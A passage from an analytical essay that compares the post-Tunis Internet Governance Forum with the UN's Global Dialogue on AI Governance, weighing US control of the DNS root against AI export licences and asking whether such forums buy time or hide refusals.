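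| Companies | They help to plan the meetings, and ICANN takes part | The UN invites them to attend and send comments |
| What the other states were promised | An equal footing, through enhanced cooperation | "A seat at the table", and discussion of skills and access |
| Duration | Five years at first; permanent since December 2025 | Annual, with a review in autumn 2027 |

The main difference, shown in the second row, is that American officials came to the IGF and defended their role there, so a Brazilian diplomat who complained about root approvals was addressing the government responsible for them. The home page of *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the United Nations' website for the event, featured two senior UN figures, the prime minister of Luxembourg and the co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. That list is weak evidence of who attended, but the US vote and Kratsios's remarks suggest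 that Washington did not intend to discuss its export licences there.

Companies matter to both forums for different reasons. ICANN's staff handled the root's paperwork but had no power over American policy, and they had their own reasons to want the Commerce Department's oversight to end. The leading AI developers can change what access foreigners get, within limits Washington sets. They also meet governments elsewhere. Amodei and Altman met G7 leaders in Evian in June, and Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) links to coverage of the wider debate, in which governments and technology leaders agreed on testing and oversight but not on who should set the rules. A government that wants access to a model will probably get further with a developer or the White House than in Geneva.

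### Buying time or hiding a refusal

On the favourable reading, the forum gave ICANN time to improve. It let the summit end without a breakdown and kept governments, engineers and companies meeting every year. By 2014 NTIA could offer the role to a "global multistakeholder community" and expect people to know what that meant. The Tunis promise was also useful, since the technical bodies borrowed its words "on an equal footing" when they turned against American oversight in 2013.

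The dates don't fit well with the idea that the forum absorbed the dispute. If it had, pressure on the United States should have eased while the forum met. Instead, 89 governments signed the Dubai treaty documents in 2012, when the IGF was six years old and still discussing the root. Snowden's disclosures then had more effect in a few months than the forum's eight annual meetings had. Pressure eased only after the United States offered in 2014 to give up its control.

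The opposite reading, that Tunis only hid the refusal, is also too strong, though the Internet Governance Project's answers to the UN support it. NTIA had published the refusal in June 2005, and American delegates repeated it in Tunis. The vague wording hid a smaller matter, whether the United States had promised to negotiate about the future of its role. European officials believed it had, American officials did not, and two working groups worked for years on a phrase that could mean either. The main harm to the challengers was wasted effort, since refusing the compromise would not have got them a transfer.

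The forum made it easy to wait, which suited the side that already held control. Waiting turned out well for the other side because Washington came to see its role as a burden, for reasons that had little to do with the IGF. Without that change, the forum could have gone on meeting indefinitely while the Commerce Department kept its role.

Waiting also does more harm with AI. During the IGF's meetings, every country's domain kept working, so a government that made no progress one year had lost little by the next. A government without the best models or enough chips may have worse defences against cyberattacks while it waits, although it can usually download a comparable model within months. If it catches up that way, the Dialogue will have contributed little.

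The Dialogue is at least clearer than Tunis was. No one can claim that the United States agreed at the Dialogue to share its control over models or chips, so a working group has no ambiguous phrase to spend years interpreting. But this also leaves the other governments without an American promise to quote later, like the one the technical bodies could quote in 2013.
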